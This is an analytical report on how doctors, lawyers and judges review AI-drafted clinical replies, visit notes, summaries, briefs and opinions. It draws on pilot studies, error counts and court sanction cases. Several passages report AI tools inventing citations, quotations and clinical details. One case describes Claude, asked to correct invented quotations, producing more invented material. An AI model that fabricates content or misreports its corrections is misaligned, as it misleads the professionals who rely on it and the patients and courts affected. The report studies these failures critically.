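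By this measure, the best models would reduce a clinician's editing by 25 to 26%. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced editing by a similar amount, 24%. Much of the editing that a draft seems to need therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than faults in the model. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* found a similar lack of consensus among 16 primary care physicians who rated replies. Their agreement on whether a draft was usable was 0.012, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is essentially none.

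However, doctors don't edit a draft until it matches what they would have written. Chen's oncologists would have had to cut about 135 words from the average draft to do that, but they cut nine. Estimating how much doctors edit from how far a draft differs from their own replies can therefore give a figure that is far too high.

The nine Indian ophthalmologists in *Editing with AI* left even more drafts unchanged. They answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft directly and telling the model what to change. With direct editing, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%), and nearly all the time they saved came from the other 110. Edited answers took 50.2 seconds on average, about as long as answers written from scratch. The averages imply that they spent roughly 21 seconds on each unchanged draft.

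When the doctors edited by instructing the model, they changed 51 drafts, or 35.4%. These answers took 85.3 seconds each on average, partly because the doctors had to give instructions one at a time and check the results. The model sometimes made the wrong change, such as deleting the second sentence when asked to delete the third. Changes were highlighted, which helped the doctors catch such mistakes, but reviewers who edit this way have to check the model's revisions as well as its draft.

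One ophthalmologist said he corrected a draft only when he strongly disagreed with it. He would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but he knowingly sent the model's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". This example doesn't show that patients would be worse off, since other surgeons might well say one week.

Other doctors in the study rated the answers written with a model as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They judged 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch harmful, compared with seven after direct editing and five after editing by instruction. The raters were not told how each answer was produced, but they could probably guess from its length, because answers written from scratch averaged about 90 characters and directly edited ones about 335. Longer answers also have an advantage on completeness. Still,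 the ratings are a good reason not to treat every unedited draft as a failure of review.

### Why heavy editing and missed errors can coexist

Clinicians can reject most drafts, rewrite many of the rest and still miss serious errors, because most edits have little to do with checking. In the ophthalmology study, the doctors deleted redundant detail 63 times, added content 43 times and changed wording 9 times, but corrected wrong or ambiguous content only 27 times. They shortened long answers, changed dollars to rupees and replaced the name of one kind of surgery with a more familiar name. A doctor can spot most of these problems just by reading the draft.

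A doctor has to reread the patient's message and work out what is wrong with the patient to notice that a draft has misjudged an emergency. But a doctor can shorten a reply about a child's stomach virus, make it warmer and add the clinic's phone number without asking whether the child has a stomach virus. This may explain how some of Biro's physicians edited a faulty draft and left the error in place, though the published counts do not show what those physicians changed.

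A low uptake rate also does not show how well clinicians review the drafts they use. Suppose clinicians use 20% of 1,000 drafts, and 5% of the 1,000 contain a serious error. If they are no more likely to discard a faulty draft than a sound one, 10 of the 200 drafts they use will be faulty. If they also miss two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, about seven patients will receive a reply with a serious error, even though the clinicians rejected 800 drafts.

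Clinicians may use drafted replies more often if better models write them. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, by Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, a major supplier of health records software, averaged 2.95 on a five-point quality scale, while drafts from systems that the hospital ran itself with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the hospital systems' drafts to need less editing, but Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

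If better drafts raised uptake from 20% to 60% and lowered the error rate from 5% to 3%, clinicians in the example would use 18 faulty drafts instead of 10. At the same detection rate, 12 patients instead of seven would receive a serious error. To keep the number at seven, clinicians would have to catch about 60% of the errors, nearly twice the share that physicians in Biro's study caught.

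## How clinicians review drafted visit notes and summaries

Physicians in the Davis pilot kept most of what the scribe wrote in their visit notes, whereas clinicians in live pilots of drafted replies left most of the drafts unused. Taylor and colleagues report that, in the notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words.

How well a clinician can check a draft depends on what they can compare it with. A doctor reviewing a visit note was at the visit and can check the note against memory, though memory fades. If the draft is a summary of a hospital stay, the doctor may have seen little of that stay and has to reopen the record.

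### From a recorded visit to a note

An ambient scribe first turns the recording into a transcript that labels each speaker. A language model then picks out the clinically relevant details and arranges them under the usual headings of a note, such as history, physical exam and plan. Most scribes do not read the patient's chart, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, so they cannot check a misheard name against it.

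Speech recognition and the language model that drafts the note both introduce errors. *For the record* cites a speech recogniser that changed "at least 16 hours a day" to "at least ten minutes" in an instruction for wearing an orthodontic facemask. Recognisers also mishear or drop sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question. The language model may attach a statement to the wrong person. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history, and another that included a discussion of chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come in about a different patient.

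An audio-only AI scribe also misses information that nobody says aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories containing 2,160 details. The scribe omitted 358 details with audio alone and 10 with video. With audio alone, it recorded a medicine's strength and form correctly only 28% of the time, presumably because people showed the packet without reading it out.

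Omissions were the most common fault in the Davis drafts, but invented content was more often dangerous. Physicians found an omission in 64 of the 356 drafts they assessed (18%) and invented content in 41 (11.5%). They rated 9 of the 41 inventions as a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. The survey counted as an omission anything the physician would have included in their own note, so some of the 64 may reflect preference. The count may also have missed some omissions, because physicians could not report details they had forgotten.

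Clinicians often review notes after they have forgotten some of the visit. Half of the assessments at Davis took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, found that physicians signed dictated notes a median of 23 hours after getting the transcript back, and in one case after 146 days.

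Forgetting a visit probably reduces a doctor's ability to catch omissions more than their ability to catch inventions. A doctor who remembers little of the visit can still notice a false statement that the patient has diabetes, because it conflicts with the chart or the treatment. But plausible inventions, such as advice the doctor often gives but did not give this time, may be nearly as hard to catch as omissions. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared review right after the visit with review a day later.

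A recording would solve much of the problem, but products differ in how long they keep one, and *For the record* favors automatic deletion where appropriate. Once a scribe has deleted the audio and transcript, the doctor has no other record of the conversation to check the note against.

However, notes that clinicians write unaided are a poor benchmark for completeness. *For the record* cites a nursing study in which 50.5% of the problems patients discussed were not recorded, and a direct comparison in which AI omitted less information than clinicians but invented more. A signed AI draft could therefore be more complete than the note it replaced but contain invented information, which the old note rarely did.

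### From a hospital record to a summary

The patient's next doctor uses a discharge summary to learn why the patient was in hospital, what the staff did and what still needs attention. A model drafts the summary by condensing material such as the admission note, daily progress notes, test results and medication lists into a page or two. If the record is too long for the model to process at once, the software first has to select or summarise parts of it.

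Outdated notes in a patient's record can lead the model to make errors. For example, doctors may suspect a blood clot on Monday and rule it out on Wednesday. If the draft lists the clot as a diagnosis, a reviewer who checks Monday's note would find apparent support for the error. To catch it, the reviewer has to know what happened later.

Because the record remains available, only time limits what the reviewer of a summary can check. To check a stated dose, a doctor can open the medication list. To find out whether the draft left out an abnormal scan that needs follow-up, the doctor may have to read the whole record, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. Omissions are therefore likely to be the harder errors to catch in summaries too.

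There is less direct evidence on how clinicians review drafted hospital summaries than on how they review visit notes. For instance, the Becker's Hospital Review account of the NYU Langone pilot does not include the number of errors that remained after residents edited the AI-written summaries.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make drafts based on patient records easier to check. Their system summarised medication lists, readings from home devices and patient dialogue, and placed charts of the data beside the sentences they supported. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They rated the system no better than writing reports themselves for saving time and effort.

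Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that doctors who remain liable for a report check all of it, however good the draft is. The physicians' ratings are consistent with that explanation but do not show what they checked. The physicians raised one minor concern and no serious ones. Since nobody had planted errors in the reports, the drafts may have been sound or the physicians may have missed something.

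### What clinicians change

A research group at the University of California, Irvine, compared AI scribes' drafts with the notes clinicians signed. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They sorted 713 edited passages by subject, and a passage could have more than one subject.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
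| --- | --- |
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Lay or clinical wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Some of these edits look like corrections. One clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg, and another replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. Other edits add detail to a statement that may have been correct, such as the change from "cramping" to "cramping at night". The table therefore shows that clinicians edit the medical content of notes, but not how often that content was wrong. The coders had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the signed notes were accurate.

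In the interview study, 30 clinicians explained why they edit drafted notes. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 precision for their specialty, 25 billing or legal requirements, and 26 professional style or ease of reading. These figures count people rather than edits, and the interviewers showed the clinicians examples of common edits, which may have prompted some answers. Still, nearly all of the clinicians had reasons to edit a note that contained no error.

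Several clinicians said they added negative findings that the scribe had left out, such as symptoms the patient denied. A doctor who always asks about certain symptoms can notice a missing answer out of habit, even without remembering the conversation. That habit would not help the doctor notice that the draft left out an unexpected remark from the patient, so the omissions clinicians miss may differ in kind from the ones they repair.

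Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, used a dictionary of everyday medical phrases and their clinical equivalents to compare 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections. They looked for swaps such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" and found at least one in only 5.8% of sections. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%. Clinicians mostly cut text and did relatively little direct translation.

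Cho and colleagues also sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how much they changed these terms:

| Group | Clinicians | Average net change in clinical terms | Sections with no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate editors | 175 | −19.2 | 5.5% |
| High-intensity editors | 28 | −142.1 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The amount of editing doesn't reliably show whether the 28 high-intensity editors checked their drafts more carefully than the four minimal editors. A count of medical terms may miss a corrected dose, and a clinician can delete half a draft for length without checking the rest. The division into three groups is also partly a product of the method, because the researchers set the algorithm to find three. The differences between clinicians are real, though, and did not vary significantly by specialty.

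Another comparison, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, examined words that express uncertainty in 62,811 pairs of sections. When clinicians replaced text, they added such words in 4,803 sections where the replaced passages had none, and removed all of them in 3,135. Of the 6,568 sections where replacements involved words that signal more or less certainty, 52% became less certain and 38% more certain. The new passages were also longer on average than the ones they replaced (5.45 words versus 3.8), which left more room for words like "possibly".

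Adding a hedge to a drafted note corrects an error only if the doctor expressed that uncertainty during the visit. One clinician complained in an interview that the scribe recorded diagnoses as definite when the clinician had said "possibly." Restoring the word corrects that error. If a doctor sounded certain during the visit and later added "likely" for legal protection, the draft already matched what the doctor said. Telling the two edits apart requires a recording of the visit.

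At Davis, ear, nose and throat doctors had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors reported errors in some drafts but changed a median of only 8.3%. The samples are small, and Taylor and colleagues did not link the ratings to the edits. Still, a hospital that used editing as a measure of error would have ranked these two specialties in the wrong order.

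These comparisons between drafts and signed notes could not reveal errors that the clinician missed, because those errors appear in both. To find them, someone has to check the note against what was said during the visit.

### What remained in dictated notes

Zhou and colleagues studied an older technology, speech recognition, using 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. The software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers carefully transcribed the original recordings themselves and used their transcripts to count the errors at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

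| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total such errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

*For the record* credits human review with cutting the share of notes with a significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, but most of that reduction came from transcriptionists. The number of such notes fell by 121, and 106 of that drop came at the transcriptionist's stage. Physicians then roughly halved the remaining errors, from 41 to 21. An ambient scribe usually sends its draft straight to the physician, so a hospital that expects a nine-tenths reduction from physicians alone is relying on a figure that mostly reflects transcriptionists' work.

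The halving is one of the few available estimates of how well physicians catch errors in their own notes, but it may not apply to notes drafted by scribes. The transcriptionists had already removed the easier errors, so physicians might catch a larger share of the errors in an unchecked draft. They might also have read less closely because they knew a professional had checked the text. A dictated note follows the physician's own words, while a scribe selects what to include from a conversation, which allows omissions and misattributions that dictation does not.

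A short omission can change the meaning of a note and still survive review. In one case, a physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The signed note read as an instruction to take the drug every four hours.

The counts partly support the idea that reviewers find omissions harder to catch. Across all errors, including trivial ones, physicians' review reduced missing words by 24% (from 174 to 133), added words by 18% (from 99 to 81), and the remaining errors, mainly misheard words, by 39%. Physicians caught missing words less often than misheard ones, but no less often than added words, which can fit a sentence just as an invented sentence can fit a note.

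Even these counts are probably too low. When two annotators marked the same sample of notes, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, although most of the errors that only one found were minor.

### Reviewing a visit from its transcript

Google's g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews a patient by text without giving medical advice, then drafts a note with a diagnosis and plan for a doctor to edit and approve. The doctor never met the patient but sees the full transcript beside the draft, so the review doesn't rely on memory or on a record that runs to hundreds of pages.

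*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested this arrangement in 60 simulated cases with actors. The doctors' edits did not significantly improve an independent panel's ratings overall. Judging by the published percentages, the edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in 4 cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43.

The reviewing doctors may have improved few of g-AMIE's diagnoses because there was little to improve. In an automated assessment, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for early-career physicians who interviewed patients under the same rules. When reviewers edited those physicians' notes, without being told who had written them, they improved the diagnoses in 20% of cases, compared with 6.7% for g-AMIE's. Reviewers therefore seem able to help when a draft has more errors.

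The 13 cases that got worse are harder to explain. Automation bias would lead a doctor to leave an error alone, but these doctors changed something the panel preferred. They may have rejected good suggestions or made reasonable edits that the panel marked down, since they often shortened notes by cutting the system's reasons for its diagnoses. The study's discussion suggests that reviewers and panel members disagreed about some cases and had different readers in mind, such as the patient or the billing department.

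A transcript makes it easier to check a draft for invented details, but it lacks answers to questions that were never asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' checklists, more than the human interviewers did. Doctors would not normally need to ask about every sign on the list, but a reviewer who wanted to know about one that g-AMIE had skipped would have had to follow up with the patient.

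Review was still slow, taking about 60% as long as a full text consultation had in an earlier study, and doctors described it as a considerable effort. They consistently corrected invented details, but this finding comes from a qualitative reading of their edits. It cannot be used to estimate how often doctors catch such errors in ordinary clinics, where they may have only a minute or two for each note.

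### Whether clinicians edit less over time

A limited search of PubMed found no study that followed the same clinicians' editing of AI drafts over months. The Irvine content analysis covered almost a year but did not examine trends. Taylor and colleagues, whose pilot lasted two months, warn that physicians' behaviour may change as a scribe becomes routine, and they recommend monitoring the share of notes left unedited.

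Two longer or controlled studies measured editing, but neither compared a clinician's early AI notes with later ones. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covered 14 emergency departments over 14 months and found that clinicians spent about as long editing AI drafts as revising their ordinary notes, with a median difference of 0.17 minutes. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* found that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after clinicians gained AI assistance, but the change did not differ significantly from that in a control group.

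If a future study finds that clinicians edit drafts less over time, better drafts would be an obvious explanation, and clinicians could still be reviewing them just as carefully. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, physicians said that updates had made the language more formal and reduced repeated diagnoses. Vendors may also use clinicians' edits to improve their models, and clinicians can improve the drafts by learning to say their findings aloud.

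Editing could also fall because clinicians have learned to trust the scribe after months of mostly sound notes, which would be automation complacency. Or they may be tired from seeing more patients and reviewing more notes. If fatigue is the cause, editing should recover when the workload is lighter or after time off, but if the cause is learned trust, it should stay low.

Researchers could test whether clinicians are editing less because drafts have improved or because review has weakened by checking a sample of drafts and signed notes against recordings every few months. The decline in editing is harmless if drafts improve and clinicians catch the same share of errors, but review has weakened if they catch a smaller share of errors of similar difficulty. The audit would not show whether a clinician overlooked an error or saw it and decided it no longer mattered, so researchers would also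 have to ask clinicians to mark everything they consider wrong, including faults they would let pass.

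## How lawyers and judges review drafted filings and opinions

Unlike a doctor checking a visit note from memory, a lawyer reviewing a drafted brief can open the cases it cites. False citations still reach judges, and judges have included some in their own rulings. In the best-documented incidents, this usually happened because nobody had opened the cited case, rather than because a reviewer had read it and missed a discrepancy.

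Most of this section draws on court orders and on letters by two judges. These sources describe review in unusual detail, but they rely heavily on the accounts of people explaining their own mistakes, sometimes while facing possible penalties.

### What a reviewer has to check

The easiest check is whether a cited case exists. The reviewer opens the cited volume to the cited page and looks for the case. Judge Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), describes a New York brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" at page 49 of volume 908 of a series of federal appeals decisions. The volume and page are real, but the opinion there upholds a criminal conviction.

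Searching for a case by name alone is less reliable. When another lawyer challenged the Himmelstein citation, the lawyer who had filed it produced a search result for a real case with nearly the same name. That case had a different volume, page and year, and did not mention the New York consumer law he was arguing about. He had meant to cite a decision of New York's highest court that he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

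Next, the reviewer checks that the quotation appears in the case, usually by searching its text. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), the housing authority's lawyers attributed a quotation to *Thompson v. Gordon*, a real Illinois decision that does not contain it.

Checking that a case supports the argument takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the case. The same lawyers wrote that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved reducing a jury's award in *Barry v. Owens-Corning*. In fact, the court had refused to reduce the $12 million award. A reviewer who confirmed only that *Barry* exists and concerns the size of a jury award would have missed the error.

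Finally, the reviewer must check whether the case is still good law, since a later court may have overruled or narrowed it. Lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case, and read any that seem to limit it. For a much-cited case, this can take longer than reading the case itself.

A plausible citation still needs checking, because a model can produce a believable case name, a correctly formatted reference and a sentence in a judge's style without a real decision behind them. Specialised legal products reduce this risk but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer cannot tell from the draft which answers are correct.

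### The duty to verify

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the person who signs or files a document responsible for it. By presenting a filing, a lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), which Failla quotes, a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they use.

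The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which the Circuit Court of Cook County quotes, lists other problems for lawyers to correct before they submit a model's output to a court, including misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and the absence of controlling authority, meaning a decision the court is bound to follow. Failing to notice that a controlling decision is absent is an error of omission, and avoiding it takes independent research.

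Courts have mostly applied existing rules to AI rather than writing new ones. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early case about invented citations, saw nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure the accuracy of their filings. The Fifth Circuit (2026) recounts proposing a special rule on AI and then dropping it. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accuracy, so the court only reminded lawyers of their duty to review what they file.

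### Three rounds of machine review

In June 2025, a lawyer for Affable Avenue, one of several sellers sued by a toy company, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Another defendant's lawyer also found eight real cases that did not contain the quotations he attributed to them.

The lawyer told Failla under oath that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then ran the brief through AI again. He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. He said he had not had time to go to a bar association library that offered access to the main legal databases.

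He suggested that the software had introduced the false citations during these checks and that he had mistaken them for corrections. That would have been a clear example of automation bias, since he would have replaced sound references on the software's suggestion. But Failla found his account neither credible nor coherent. She accepted only that AI had invented the cases and that he had failed to verify them.

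The lawyer's later conduct makes automation bias a weaker explanation, because he had been told repeatedly that the machine was wrong and still did not check its output. After the warning about his brief, he filed a response that attributed to *Mata* a quotation from an article about the case. He then submitted the proposed brief with the false Himmelstein citation. Failla found that he either knew his citations were likely to be false or deliberately avoided finding out, and she entered a default judgment against his client.

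Judge Failla added that the lawyer would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were entirely true, because he had submitted cases without reading them.

### Partners who relied on each other

In *Jordan*, the Chicago Housing Authority was challenging a $24 million verdict for two children exposed to lead paint. A partner at its law firm used ChatGPT while drafting parts of the motion, which cited an invented case called *Mack v. Anderson*. She told the judge she knew ChatGPT could hallucinate but not that it could make up whole cases. She also said she expected other partners to review her work before the firm filed it.

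The lawyers did review the motion, according to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*. Lead counsel, who signed it, said he had given it a final check for typos and for the accuracy of facts from the trial. He had not expected to check the citations to more than 58 cases, and he relied on a partner who specialised in appeals. He and the drafter could each assume that someone else was responsible for checking her cases, either before the motion reached him or after it left her.

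Lead counsel also said that he had no reason to suspect AI because the firm prohibited it. A letter from the firm shows that this policy, which allowed exceptions with approval, ended five days before the motion was filed. The new policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously. The drafter followed neither policy. A reviewer who treats a ban as proof that nobody used AI loses a reason to check.

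A reviewer could have seen a warning sign in the *Mack* citation without opening a database. The motion attributed the decision to the Illinois Supreme Court but cited a series that publishes decisions of the state's intermediate appellate court. The case was also suspiciously helpful, because it supported the housing authority on an evidence dispute that lead counsel had lost repeatedly during the trial, yet nobody had cited it before.

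Lead counsel argued that he could not reasonably have read every case, but the Circuit Court of Cook County held that a reasonable inquiry would at least have included reading a newly discovered, favourable case on the central dispute. This is a sensible way to prioritise checking, because one person may not be able to read fifty-eight cases closely at the end of a project but can still read one that could change the outcome.

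In May 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyer reported that he could not find *Mack*. At a hearing 58 days later, lead counsel insisted three times that the problem involved only one case. The plaintiffs then identified 14 places where the motion misrepresented what a case had decided. One invented citation is good evidence that nobody checked the others, so the firm should have reviewed them all as soon as it learned about *Mack*.

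The firm blamed AI for only two invented cases across three filings. If that is correct, its lawyers produced the other false holdings and quotations without AI, and the same review missed those too. The firm may not have identified every use of AI, but counting all of these errors as failures to review machine text would probably exaggerate AI's role.

The judge ordered lead counsel to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, and struck two sections of the motion. He did not fine the drafter, partly because the Illinois sanctions rule applies to the person who signs. The $59,500 total matched the 59.5 hours the plaintiffs' lawyer had spent uncovering the errors and seeking sanctions, at $1,000 an hour. Checking the motion before filing would almost certainly have taken less time, since much of that lawyer's work was legal argument about the consequences.

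### Asking the model to correct itself

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana case from May 2026, a lawyer used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk who reviewed the draft found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, but it invented more material, and the lawyer filed the new version without reading it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the judge's order at length.

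The clerk's work shows that finding an error and correcting it are separate steps. A study that recorded only what the clerk noticed would have counted the review as at least a partial success. But a detection rate based on the filed brief would not count an error as detected if the clerk found it and the model left it in or replaced it with another.

The brief was revised after the clerk checked it, and the lawyer filed the new version without looking at it. By contrast, the ophthalmologists who edited answers by instructing the model saw its changes highlighted. The lawyer later promised that someone with a law degree would check every citation and quotation before filing, which at least puts the check after the last rewrite.

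The judge fined the lawyer $1,000, crediting his candour and the steps he had taken since. He also said that the lawyer knew the risks and that his trust in Claude was hard to understand.

### Deference, neglect and reliance on a colleague

*Brooks* fits the definition of automation bias better than the other two cases. The lawyer had clear evidence that Claude had invented quotations, yet he let it correct the brief instead of checking it himself. Even so, the order does not establish why he did this. He may have believed that Claude would fix the errors once he pointed them out, or he may have been short of time and willing to take a chance.

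Neglect describes *Flycatcher* better than automation bias does. In *Jordan*, reliance on colleagues explains much of what lead counsel did. By his own account, he did not know that a machine had written any of the motion, so he can't have deferred to one. The drafter used ChatGPT's research without reading the cases, which may have been automation bias, although she was also counting on her partners.

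In several other cases, lawyers relied on someone else's work. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a lawyer who left the drafting and review of a brief to a law clerk and another lawyer. He did not know that someone had run the brief through ChatGPT or a similar program, and he admitted that he had not checked the final citations. In Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu*, a lawyer on a joint filing said he learned of his co-counsel's use of AI when the judge demanded an explanation.

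Adding lawyers to a brief does not necessarily add checks, because each lawyer may assume that another has read the cited cases. In *Gentry v. Thompson*, Judge Barbier (2026) ordered four lawyers for the defendants to explain a brief with nine invented citations.

Distinguishing automation bias from ordinary neglect requires knowing how the same lawyer treats a junior colleague's draft. A lawyer who reads the cases cited in that draft but not those cited in a model's is deferring to the machine, while one who reads neither has a general problem with checking. Court orders rarely include this comparison, because the duty to verify is the same either way. They show that lawyers file false citations, but they are poor evidence of how many would have done so without AI.

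### Opinions that judges withdrew

Judges also sign text drafted by others, usually law clerks and sometimes interns. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew documents containing serious errors after staff had used AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the mistakes included misquoted state law, fake quotations attributed to defendants and references to people who did not appear in the case.

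Judge Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against the policies of both his chambers and the intern's law school. Staff then mistakenly released an early draft of the opinion on June 30, before the usual levels of review. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to them.

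Judge Wingate (2025) gave a similar explanation for a temporary restraining order issued on July 20. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it from public information in the court file. Wingate called the cause a lapse in human oversight, because his staff had posted an early draft that skipped the final review.

If these explanations are right, the two incidents provide very little evidence of how well judges' staff detect errors, because the drafts went out before the normal review. But the judges themselves gave both explanations, in reply to a senator's questions. Neither judge made clear in the letters whether they had read the draft before it became an official decision. The errors would show a failure in the judge's own review only if the judge had read the draft; otherwise, the problem was with how chambers release documents.

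Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. This should catch invented cases, and it lets a reader check quotations against the attached pages. But catching a draft that names someone unconnected to the lawsuit requires checking the case record.

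Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review procedure. The stronger review may matter more than the written ban, because the intern had already ignored an unwritten one. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes guidance that instead allows courts to experiment with AI. That guidance recommends that users independently verify all AI output and cautions against delegating decisions to AI.

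### Why the number of caught cases is not an error rate

In most of these incidents, somebody on the other side or elsewhere in the lawsuit exposed the errors.

| Document | Who raised the errors | Time after filing or release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affable's brief in *Flycatcher* | Another defendant's lawyer | 2 days |
| Post-trial motion in *Jordan* | The plaintiffs' lawyer | 64 days |
| Briefs in *Brooks* | The judge | Unknown |
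| Neals's opinion | A defence lawyer | 22 days |
| Wingate's order | The defendants | At most 3 days |

Opponents have a strong reason to look up citations that hurt their case, but uncontested filings don't get this check, and opponents can be careless. In June 2026, a Mississippi federal judge sanctioned four lawyers from both sides of a contract dispute for failing to prevent hallucinations in their filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026).

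Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of such incidents. According to the software vendor Vaquill, it contained 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. A copy from May listed 1,455, so the total grew by half in about five months.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers legal decisions about hallucinated content, but does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. An error enters the list only if someone notices it, a court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. If half of all faulty filings got that far, the 2,184 cases would represent about 4,400 faulty filings. If only one in fifty did, they would represent about 109,000.

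Even if we knew the true number of faulty filings, we couldn't calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted the filings that people drafted with AI. The list could be growing because lawyers are reviewing drafts less carefully, but it could equally be growing because more people draft with AI, opponents have learned to look for invented cases, or more judges write about them. The American share of 68% may also reflect where decisions are easy to find.

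The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts wrote in October 2025 that it knew of incidents anecdotally but did not systematically track them nationwide. It collected data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases.

Charlotin's list is also an imperfect count of lawyers' failures, because it includes hallucinated citations filed by people representing themselves and some decisions in which someone alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it. It probably underrepresents errors of omission the most, since an opponent can prove that a cited case does not exist but usually cannot tell that a model left out a real one.

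### Experiments with law students

A randomized trial avoids counting only the people who got caught. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had upper-level law students complete six legal tasks using Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources; o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI; or no AI.

Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. In five of the six tasks, they also raised productivity, a measure that combines quality and time. The significant productivity gains ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students with Vincent AI submitted about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those with o1-preview submitted more. A lawyer using o1-preview could therefore produce better work in less time but be more likely to include false information in a filing.

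The group without AI provides a baseline that court orders lack. Students working without AI also made errors that the researchers classed as hallucinations, and Vincent AI added almost none. This is a reason not to assume that every drafting tool makes filings less accurate. Both products date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

The trial measured finished work, not review on its own. A low number of hallucinations could mean that the tool made few or that the students removed many, and the difference matters to a lawyer who signs without checking. The students also had no client or judge to answer to, and they wrote the work themselves, whereas a supervising partner or a judge approves somebody else's draft.

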